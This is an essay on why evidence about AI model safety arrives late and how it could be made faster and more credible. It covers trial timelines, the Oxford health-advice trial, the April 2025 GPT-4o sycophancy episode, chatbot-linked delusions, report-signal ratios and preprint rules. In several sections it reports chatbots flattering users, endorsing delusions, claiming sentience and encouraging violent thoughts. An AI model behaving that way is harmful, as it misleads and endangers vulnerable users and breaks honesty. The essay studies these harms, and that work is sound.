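# Producing timely and credible safety evidence about fast-changing AI

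## Why evidence about AI models arrives late

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) try to find out what harm a system can do, how often, and to whom. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to write software, answer questions and decide what to do about symptoms such as stomach pain. Developers replace these models every few weeks or months, but a careful study of one model can take a year or more. By the time the study appears, most users have moved to a newer model, and regulators, hospitals and the public have had to make decisions without its findings.

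The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may introduce ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that the evidence may become clear only after it is too late to use it.

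Regulators of drugs and chemicals face a similar choice, but a drug's formula stays the same during a trial, so even a late result describes the drug being sold. A result about an AI model describes one version, meaning one fixed release, and often nobody has tested whether it transfers to later versions.

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have and outsiders lack. Tests before release are poor predictors of how a model will perform in use, a problem they call the evaluation gap. Developers also keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and how the model scored on internal tests. Rapid progress makes both problems worse, since capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. To get evidence sooner, researchers collect accounts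 that practitioners post online, release papers before peer review, run trials that give results in weeks, have journals judge study plans before the results exist, and continually update literature reviews.

### The stages of a study

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or tasks to conditions by chance, such as with or without a chatbot, so that they can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. For preregistration, they file a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. In peer review, a journal sends the finished paper to other specialists, who criticise it and advise the editors whether to publish. A preprint is a paper its authors post publicly before peer review. A systematic review comes last because researchers need existing studies to gather, using a stated search and stated rules for inclusion, and weigh together.

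A trial of an AI model goes through seven stages, mostly one after another. The team first needs funding, and grants often come only once concern about a technology is high. It needs access to the model and, for many questions, to usage records that only the developer holds. An ethics committee then has to approve the experiment if it involves people. Data collection, analysis, peer review and publication follow. Researchers usually choose a model early, because the plan they submit for approval describes what participants will use, and the model gets older during every later stage.

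Two large audits give some idea of the total delay. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. Neither audit separately measures the time taken by funding, access or ethics approval. Two other sources cover the pace of model releases and adoption. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, counted flagship releases by OpenAI and by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported usage data from Vercel, which hosts web applications.

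| Interval | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, from design to publication | 1 to 2 years | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Submission of a paper to its publication | about 180 days (median) | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Age of the newest model in a medical randomised trial, at publication | 21 months (median) | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Age of the newest model in a medical preprint, at posting | 3 months (median) | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
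| Gap between flagship releases, OpenAI and Anthropic together, January to September 2026 | 19 days (average) | 新智元 |
| Half-life of a model among Vercel's users | 6 weeks | Cawley |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves very roughly six to eighteen months for everything from designing a trial to submitting the paper. The last stages alone are long compared with the time between releases. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together release nine flagship models in 180 days. If a model steadily loses half its traffic every six weeks, about 5% is left after 180 days and about 0.25% after a year. Vercel's users are software teams, which can switch models easily, so hospitals and schools probably switch more slowly. Releases within one product line are also more than 19 days apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September,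 at intervals of about two months.

The delay has grown. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how old the newest model named in each study was when the study came out. The mean age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the drift.

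Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag comes mainly from which models researchers pick, rather than from slow research, and that researchers could therefore fix it. In their sample, 62% of randomised trials had tested a family of models that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

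I would not lean on this too hard, if only because the comparison rests on 22 trials.

The measure can also understate how far slow studies lag. In their main analysis, Bin Tareaf and colleagues appear to assume that a study tested a recent release of the model family it names, since they run a separate "pessimistic" analysis that assumes the earliest release. The lag widens about twice as fast in that analysis. A trial that tested an early GPT-4 and took two years to publish could count as current for as long as OpenAI kept releasing models under that name. Both causes probably contribute.

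### The Oxford trial of chatbot health advice

On 9 February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a preregistered randomised trial that a University of Oxford team had earlier posted as a preprint. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,298 online participants, selected to represent the demographics of UK adults. Each read a medical scenario, then tried to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Doctors helped write ten such scenarios, which according to Reuters (2026) ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain.

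Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University* describes four groups. Three used a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models working alone identified the condition about 95% of the time and the right action about 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time, and did no better than the control group.

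To see what had gone wrong, the team read 30 of the conversations by hand. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information back (Nature Asia, 2026). About half of the mistakes seemed to start with the user, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. It describes two participants given the same scenario of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of a terrible headache, and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

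The New York Times article dates the sessions to about a year earlier. ChatGPT had changed considerably since then. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*) and GPT-5.2 in December. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 was the most popular choice by late January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, four days after the trial came out.

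A faster team would have had much the same trouble. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day, about six months after its launch, and GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The choice of GPT-4o was not unusual either, since Gringras and Salahshoor found it to be the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026.

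Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reported that Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, objected that the study covered only three specific models, and added that ChatGPT had since moved on to GPT-5.2. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models were significantly better at health questions than the one in the study. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, interprets the result as a finding about people, who struggle to get useful advice from the AI even though it has the medical knowledge.

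The results support Mahdi on naming the condition. The models alone were right 95% of the time, so a more knowledgeable successor could gain only five points, while accuracy was about sixty points lower when people used the models. The complaint is stronger on choosing an action, because the models alone were right only 56% of the time, and a better model could raise that figure regardless of who types the question.

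Newer models may also converse differently. According to OpenAI's spokesperson, current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version did. Asking these questions is a sensible way to help users who leave out an important symptom, but it would take another trial to find out whether people then make better decisions.

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. In the paper, the researchers concluded that none of the models they tested was ready for direct patient care. In the university's announcement, one of them, the doctor Rebecca Payne, made the much wider claim that "AI just isn't ready" for the physician's role. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in their audit generalize in the same way from particular models to AI as a whole. The narrower claim is still of some practical use, because OpenAI left GPT-4o available to outside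 developers who build their own products on it.

### Orben and Matias on missing evidence

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who leads a technology research lab at Cornell, think the delay starts well before a paper reaches a journal. Their article *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (*Science*, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest found that online content had played a part in her death, yet scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies do harm.

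The University of Cambridge describes a cycle that starts when technology firms put too little money into research on the safety of their own products. The work then falls to universities and charities, which have a fraction of the resources and often cannot get the data, so they fail to produce strong causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments find it harder to regulate, and firms that face little regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

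The two researchers making this argument would like their field to have more support, and they do not measure how much of the delay each link in the cycle causes. Their account of who holds the data matches that of Bengio and colleagues. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, went further, telling Axios that the only checks on AI development are internal to the firms.

The Oxford trial partly fits the diagnosis. Outsiders ran it with money from public funders, a foundation and Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Their list of funders includes none of the three developers. The trial did not need data from the developers, because the participants produced it. But critics could fairly say that people asking about an invented illness may behave differently from people asking about their own. Records of real users describing real symptoms to ChatGPT would help to settle this,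 but they belong to OpenAI.

Matias also warns that complaints about inadequate science can cause delay. The complaint that a result is out of date carries that risk. If nearly every trial appears after its model has a successor, dismissing results on old versions would exclude nearly every trial and leave almost no trial evidence against current models. A fairer rule would require critics to name the change in the new version that should alter the result, as OpenAI did with its follow-up questions.

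Orben and Matias want public registries of harms. They also want researchers to start testing remedies while still gathering evidence of harm, once the evidence meets a lower threshold that they call minimum viable evidence. Part of their reason is trust. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* argues that people who experience a harm need a response urgently, and that scientists alienate them by asking them to wait for more evidence.

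### Four tests of credibility

Faster evidence helps only if people have good reason to believe it. Evidence is unbiased when nothing in the design or analysis pushes the result in one direction. The Oxford team used both random assignment, which guards against comparing groups that differed from the start, and preregistration, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing which one gives the most appealing result.

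A study's relevance to real use depends on how closely its people, tasks and model version resemble those the decision concerns. A study can be unbiased and still lack this relevance, as a fair medical exam for chatbots would. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The Oxford trial is strong on people, weaker on tasks because the illnesses were invented, and weakest on model version.

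To reproduce a result, another team must know exactly what the first team tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, the lowest share of any empirical study design. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in 18.4% of the full texts they examined. The date matters because developers withdraw models and sometimes change one without changing its name.

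Independence means that the people who run a study and decide whether to publish it do not rely on the developer for money, data or permission. A firm has a stake in what a study of its product finds. Matias, quoted by the University of Cambridge, compares technology executives with the oil and chemical industries, which he says used the slow pace of science to deflect evidence about their responsibility. A developer's results can still be correct, and they often come first, because its staff can test a model before anyone else has it. OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions described the models people were using in March 2026, which the Oxford trial could not do. But the figure came from internal data, so readers had to trust the company.

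## Reports from practitioners and users on social media

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can examine it, and some people post their observations within hours. Most of these posts are of little use to safety researchers. Practitioner reports are among the useful ones. In these, people who use AI at work, or who treat or teach people who use it, describe what they have seen without running a formal study. For example, a psychiatrist might write that several patients arrived with similar delusions after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

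### From a post to a study

Turning a social media post into solid evidence takes several steps. Someone posts about odd behavior, such as a chatbot praising a hopeless business plan, and other people reply with similar cases. The cases then have to be verified by repeating the prompt, reading the whole conversation or checking medical records. To estimate how often the problem occurs, researchers need to know how many people used the model without trouble. A formal study can then compare users with similar non-users, or one model with another, to find out whether the AI caused the harm.

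A cluster of reports can form over a weekend, while the later steps can take more than a year. Journalists often cover a cluster before anyone has verified it. The public may then hear that a harm is real and common when researchers know only that several people have described it.

Where people post affects what they report and how easily others can check it. AI researchers, journalists and developers' employees use X, where a short post can reach a company's executives the same day. Reddit has forums for single products and problems. Most of its users write under pseudonyms, so relatives of someone in a crisis can describe the crisis in detail, but readers can rarely confirm who they are. On LinkedIn, people write under their own names and job titles, which makes them easier to identify but gives them a reason to please employers and clients. Professional groups can survey their members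 directly, as the Society of Digital Psychiatry did for JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. On researchers' forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, readers tend to ask for the exact prompts and code, and some try to reproduce the result.

Experts' reports still need checking. Doctors mostly see the people who became ill, and practitioners can misjudge even their own work. In one trial, software developers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

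### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of honest or useful answers.

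OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, three days after completing the update's release, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that free users had the old version back, as The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April.

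Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model based on the evaluation and A/B test results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

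Part of the reason is probably how OpenAI trained the update. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then relied on much the same kind of information, namely whether people liked the replies. A user may well enjoy one flattering answer and become uneasy only after the tenth, or after seeing ChatGPT praise a stranger's terrible idea just as warmly. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 30 April in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

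User reports work about as well as they can in a case like this. The flattery was visible in a single reply, so anyone who saw a screenshot could type the same prompt and check. Many people could do so, since 500 million used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The developer could verify the complaints against its own data and had an earlier version ready to restore.

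It is harder to tell how much the public posts contributed, because OpenAI mentions user feedback and internal monitoring together in its account. The company was at least under pressure, because several journalists who wanted to cover the problem had already contacted Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. The posts also did not show how often the model flattered people or whether anyone was harmed.

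OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. It did not announce the flattering version in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. That version was in general use for only a few days. A post that complains about "GPT-4o" without a date could describe any of several models that behaved differently.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release for bad behaviour based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B test results look good.

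### Chatbots and delusions

Delusions are much harder to investigate. A delusion is a belief that a person holds despite strong evidence against it, for example, that a dead relative is sending messages through a computer. It can develop over weeks, often in someone who has other reasons to be ill, and nobody can check a report of one by retyping a prompt.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, asked in a 2023 editorial whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking). Chatbot users and especially their relatives have been writing to him ever since, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, wrote on X that contact with chatbots had worsened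 the recent psychotic episodes of a dozen of his patients.

By then the press was using the term "AI psychosis", which suggests that AI is the cause. But Sakata explained in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* that people arrive with vulnerabilities and that AI speeds up and intensifies the illness. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues questioned the word "psychosis", because the cases they analysed showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

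**Estimates of frequency.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Outsiders could not have produced these estimates, because only OpenAI can search all the conversations.

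The figure counts possible cases, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that some may be false positives. Suppose that 100 people in a million are psychotic, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 healthy people along with the 100 who are ill. The figure also doesn't distinguish people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already unwell and happened to use it.

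Østergaard's team searched the hospital records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and posted a preprint on 20 November 2025, about three months after Sakata's post. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the team found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening delusions. Other patients seemed to benefit, for example by using chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

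This study improved on the posts because patients entered it through their doctors' notes, without having to contact a journalist or post online. But the notes still depend on what doctors think to ask. Mentions of harmful chatbot use rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He also suspects that doctors missed many cases.

Case reports give the detail needed to consider causes of delusions or mania other than chatbot use. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman whose delusions cleared up but returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively, so any of these could have contributed. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe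 a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. His chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they do not consider it the main cause.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from chat logs supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm, or by their families. The team defined 28 kinds of message, had a language model label every message, and compared a sample of 560 labels with the researchers' own judgments. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

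The logs confirm that chatbots said such things, which a post alone can rarely establish, but they cannot show how typical this is. The team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so its finding that every participant showed delusional thinking is a result of how it chose the sample.

In March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues published a controlled test in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which they gave three versions of ChatGPT both psychotic and neutral prompts. Psychiatric News quotes their conclusion that every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts at an unacceptable rate. The test isolates the model's behaviour well, but it involved no patients, so it could not measure how such replies affect patients' health.

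Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions and decided to search the centre's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The resulting cohort study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 7 October 2026 and covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes contained a relevant mention of AI. In 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

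The results fit Sakata's qualification quite well. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Beyond what the posts had established, they found that 17 of the 28 were having a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. However, 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

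Two of the study's other figures are weaker than they look. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, though they add that their design cannot establish causation. The months after the release make up 57% of those they searched, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness were growing, so most cases would have fallen there whichever model people used. They also write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the match could be accidental because the denominators are so different. OpenAI counted users and messages in a single week, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients with a documented problem over more than three years.

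The study appeared fourteen months after Sakata's post and almost eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so its findings may not apply to current versions. OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in challenging mental health conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) offers a test of delusion-linked behaviour that researchers could run on each new model, and argues that such tests should use long conversations like those vulnerable people have.

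The formal literature on AI psychosis is still small. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, included 119 articles, seven of them on AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases.

### What the posts leave out

A post describes cases without giving a denominator, the number of people who could have had the problem. Sakata's dozen patients would suggest a more common problem if he had treated 50 people that year than if he had treated 2,000. A very rare harm can still produce many true news stories when a product has many users. With 500 million weekly users, a harm that affects one user in a million each week would produce 500 cases a week.

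A published rate can be misreported when people repeat it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a summary of a New York Times survey of therapists and psychiatrists, gave OpenAI's 0.07% as the monthly share of users, but OpenAI had reported it as a weekly share. The monthly share would be higher unless the same people showed signs every week.

Posts also lack a comparison group. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Readers can't interpret that figure without the same measurement for people who talked to the same models for months and stayed well. If the figure for them were 75%, sycophancy alone would explain little.

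Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, included a comparison group. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and identified those at elevated risk of psychosis with a standard questionnaire. People who had tried generative AI scored no higher on psychosis risk than people who never had. But among those who had tried it, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether heavy use aggravates symptoms or distressed people turn to chatbots more often.

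The cases that people post about are also less independent than they appear. Moore and colleagues recruited many of the 19 participants in their log study through a support group, and journalists referred others. Some had already featured in prominent news stories, and many also gave interviews for a separate study. Counting the news stories, the log study and the interview study as three sources would therefore count some people three times. The reports about Sakata's patients are also connected. He described them on X and was then quoted in The Wall Street Journal, whose article became the basis of Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025).

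Social media reports are distorted by a strong selection effect, meaning that the cases people report differ from the ones they leave out. People post about the unusual, and hardly anyone writes that a chatbot gave a sensible answer.

### Amplified, organised and AI-written posts

Social media platforms promote posts that get reactions, so an alarming post may reach millions while a correction reaches a few thousand. Readers who have seen the alarm may interpret their own experience in the same terms. Some will recognise a real problem they had missed, and others will relabel an ordinary annoyance as the reported harm. A rise in posts after a viral story is therefore poor evidence that the harm is rising.

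People can also coordinate their posts. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who missed the old model campaigned on X and Reddit under the hashtag #keep4o. They were real people with a sincere complaint, but the number of posts reflected how well they had organised as well as how many users agreed. A competitor, or someone suing a developer, could organise a similar but less sincere campaign. Shared wording, newly created accounts and bursts of posts within minutes of each other are warning signs. Asking for the user's full conversation with the model is a better check, because a full conversation is harder to fake convincingly.

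AI-written text makes it even harder to tell whether accounts come from different people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest, carried a Verge report that the detection company GPTZero had classified 42% of LinkedIn posts as fully AI-written in July 2026, up from 30% in March. LinkedIn said that it had cut views of low-quality AI posts by 40% since April. Detectors make mistakes, and a nurse may use a chatbot to tidy up a true account. But differences in style used to be a weak sign that two accounts came from two people. That sign is now less reliable, because one person can produce a hundred differently worded accounts in minutes, and two honest clinicians who use the same chatbot as an editor may sound alike.

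### How drug regulators handle similar reports

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but the regulators often do not know how many people took the drug without trouble, or how many had the side effect and never reported it.

Analysts can compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. The same calculation works for AI models.

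| Reports on | Mention the harm | Mention other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The harm appears in 40 of the 1,000 reports on one model (4%) and in 90 of the 9,000 reports on the others (1%), so it is four times as common in reports on that model. At the 1% rate, that model would have had about 10 such reports instead of 40.

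Under a common rule in drug safety, a result counts as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. It is about 63 in this example, which passes easily.

A signal is a reason to investigate. It doesn't measure how common the harm is among users, because the calculation divides by the number of reports, not the number of users. Suppose the model has 100 million users and the other models have 50 million combined. The model then has 0.4 reports of the harm per million users, and the others have 1.8. Its ratio is still 4, although its users report the harm less than a quarter as often.

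The ratio can also hide a problem. If the model's users sent another 3,000 complaints about flattery, the 40 reports would make up 1% of 4,000 and the ratio would fall to 1, even though the harm had not changed. Duplicate reports can make the ratio exaggerate a problem. If 30 of the 40 reports retold the other 10, removing them would leave 10 out of 970, and a ratio of about 1.

For this reason, drug-safety staff read the individual reports behind a signal. They look for duplicates, check whether the symptom began after the patient took the drug, and consider what else could explain it. If the signal survives these checks, researchers can use health records or a new study to estimate an actual rate. Bergson and colleagues similarly followed up what Vanderbilt's clinicians had noticed, though they had no ratio to start from.

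### Registries and testing by the public

To calculate such a ratio for AI, someone has to collect the reports in a consistent form. An incident registry is a public or official database of harms or failures of AI systems. Two voluntary registries, the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), include many items from the news. The AI Incident Database, for instance, holds the Futurism article that retells The Wall Street Journal's report. A ratio calculated from such entries would partly measure how often journalists write about each model.

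The OECD's monitor also shows how a registry can state a finding more strongly than the researchers did. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) covers the Danish record study. Its AI-generated summary mentions the 54,000 patients but not the 38 who seemed to have come to harm, and the explanation below it states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health. The researchers had stressed that their study did not document a direct causal relationship.

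Orben and Matias propose collecting reports directly from the public, regardless of what the law requires developers to disclose. The University of Cambridge compares their proposal to schemes in which people report polluted waterways or car crashes. They also suggest recording the involvement of AI in existing registries, such as mortality records and domestic violence databases. This could partly solve the denominator problem. A death register aims to include everyone who died, whether or not the family contacted a journalist, so researchers could compare deaths that involved a chatbot with deaths that did not. But officials would have to ask about chatbots every time, or the register would repeat the Danish problem of uneven awareness.

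A useful report to any registry would identify the exact model and date, include the full conversation, and say whether the case has appeared elsewhere. It should also say whether the chatbot's memory of earlier chats was on, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, wants to involve the public in the testing. Chatbots and other digital products behave differently for different people, so laboratory tests may never reveal a problem that thousands of users have. In its Community Reports projects, people who have had a problem help to define it, gather data that could confirm or disprove it, and discuss the results with the organisation's researchers. Complaints would also contribute to a "Bad if True" list of unconfirmed harms. Researchers would move entries up, down or off the list as evidence came in, and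 could cite an entry when applying for funding.

Participatory testing can supply much of the information that scattered posts lack. If 500 volunteers send the same prompts to the same two models on the same day, the organisers know how many people took part, can compare the models, and can count each person once. Volunteers still differ from typical users, and a company that recognised the prompts could tune its model to them. This kind of test would have suited the GPT-4o update, because the flattery was visible in ordinary replies.

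It would be unethical to ask volunteers to talk to a chatbot until they develop a delusion, but people can donate conversations they have already had to help researchers study harms like this. The Human Line Project, the support group that helped Moore and colleagues, obtained its members' consent and removed identifying details before sharing their logs. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could help establish whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use.

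## Preprints and papers that developers publish themselves

Researchers can make a finished study public within days by posting a preprint. The Oxford trial of chatbot health advice went online as a preprint in April 2025, more than nine months before *Nature Medicine* published it. GPT-4o was still the default model in ChatGPT when the preprint appeared, so readers could act on the results while most users still had a model of that name.

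Developers also publish their own reports, which no journal has reviewed either.

### How a paper gets onto arXiv

Most AI researchers post their preprints on arXiv, a free repository. After an author uploads a paper, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field checks that it is in the right category and is likely to interest professional researchers. If the moderator sees no problem, they do nothing and the paper goes up, according to arXiv's help page *Volunteer Moderators*.

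Preprint moderators can reject a paper if they notice plagiarised or falsified content, but they do not peer-review it. For a safety study, they do not check whether the researchers tested the model version they name, or whether the grading program scored the model's replies correctly.

Papers submitted by 2 p.m. US Eastern time, Monday to Thursday, normally appear at 8 p.m. the same day, according to the help page *Availability of submissions*. Unless moderators hold a paper back, it appears six to 30 hours after submission midweek, and up to 78 hours around a weekend.

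Peer review takes far longer. Gringras and Salahshoor report a median of about 180 days from submission to publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, took submissions for its 2025 meeting until mid-May, announced its decisions in September and met in December. A preprint therefore saves roughly four to six months. It does not shorten earlier stages, such as running a year-long trial.

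Authors can correct a preprint by posting a new version. Earlier versions stay public, and arXiv asks authors to indicate what they changed, as *To replace an article* explains. But a reader who saved the first version may never see the correction, and arXiv leaves revisions after the fifth version out of its daily email. Anyone who cites a preprint should therefore give the version number.

Once arXiv has announced a paper, nobody can remove it completely. According to *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason and has no full text, while the earlier versions remain available. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers, roughly 0.6% of the about 2.5 million papers arXiv held at the time. The share of seriously flawed papers is probably higher, because papers are usually withdrawn only when an author admits the mistake.

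### Tighter rules since October 2025

AI tools have made papers much easier to write. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Gault (2026) describes how arXiv tightened its rules in response.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A journal or conference must accept a computer science review article or position paper, after peer review, before its authors can post it |
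| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit AI-written text without checking it face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each author may submit two new papers a month and have three active submissions at a time |

The first change has the most direct effect on safety evidence. When arXiv announced it in *Attention Authors* (2025), moderators were receiving large numbers of reviews that arXiv called "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology, according to The Decoder. A team that tests a chatbot can still post its results at once, but a review of twenty such tests, or a policy argument based on them, has to wait for peer review.

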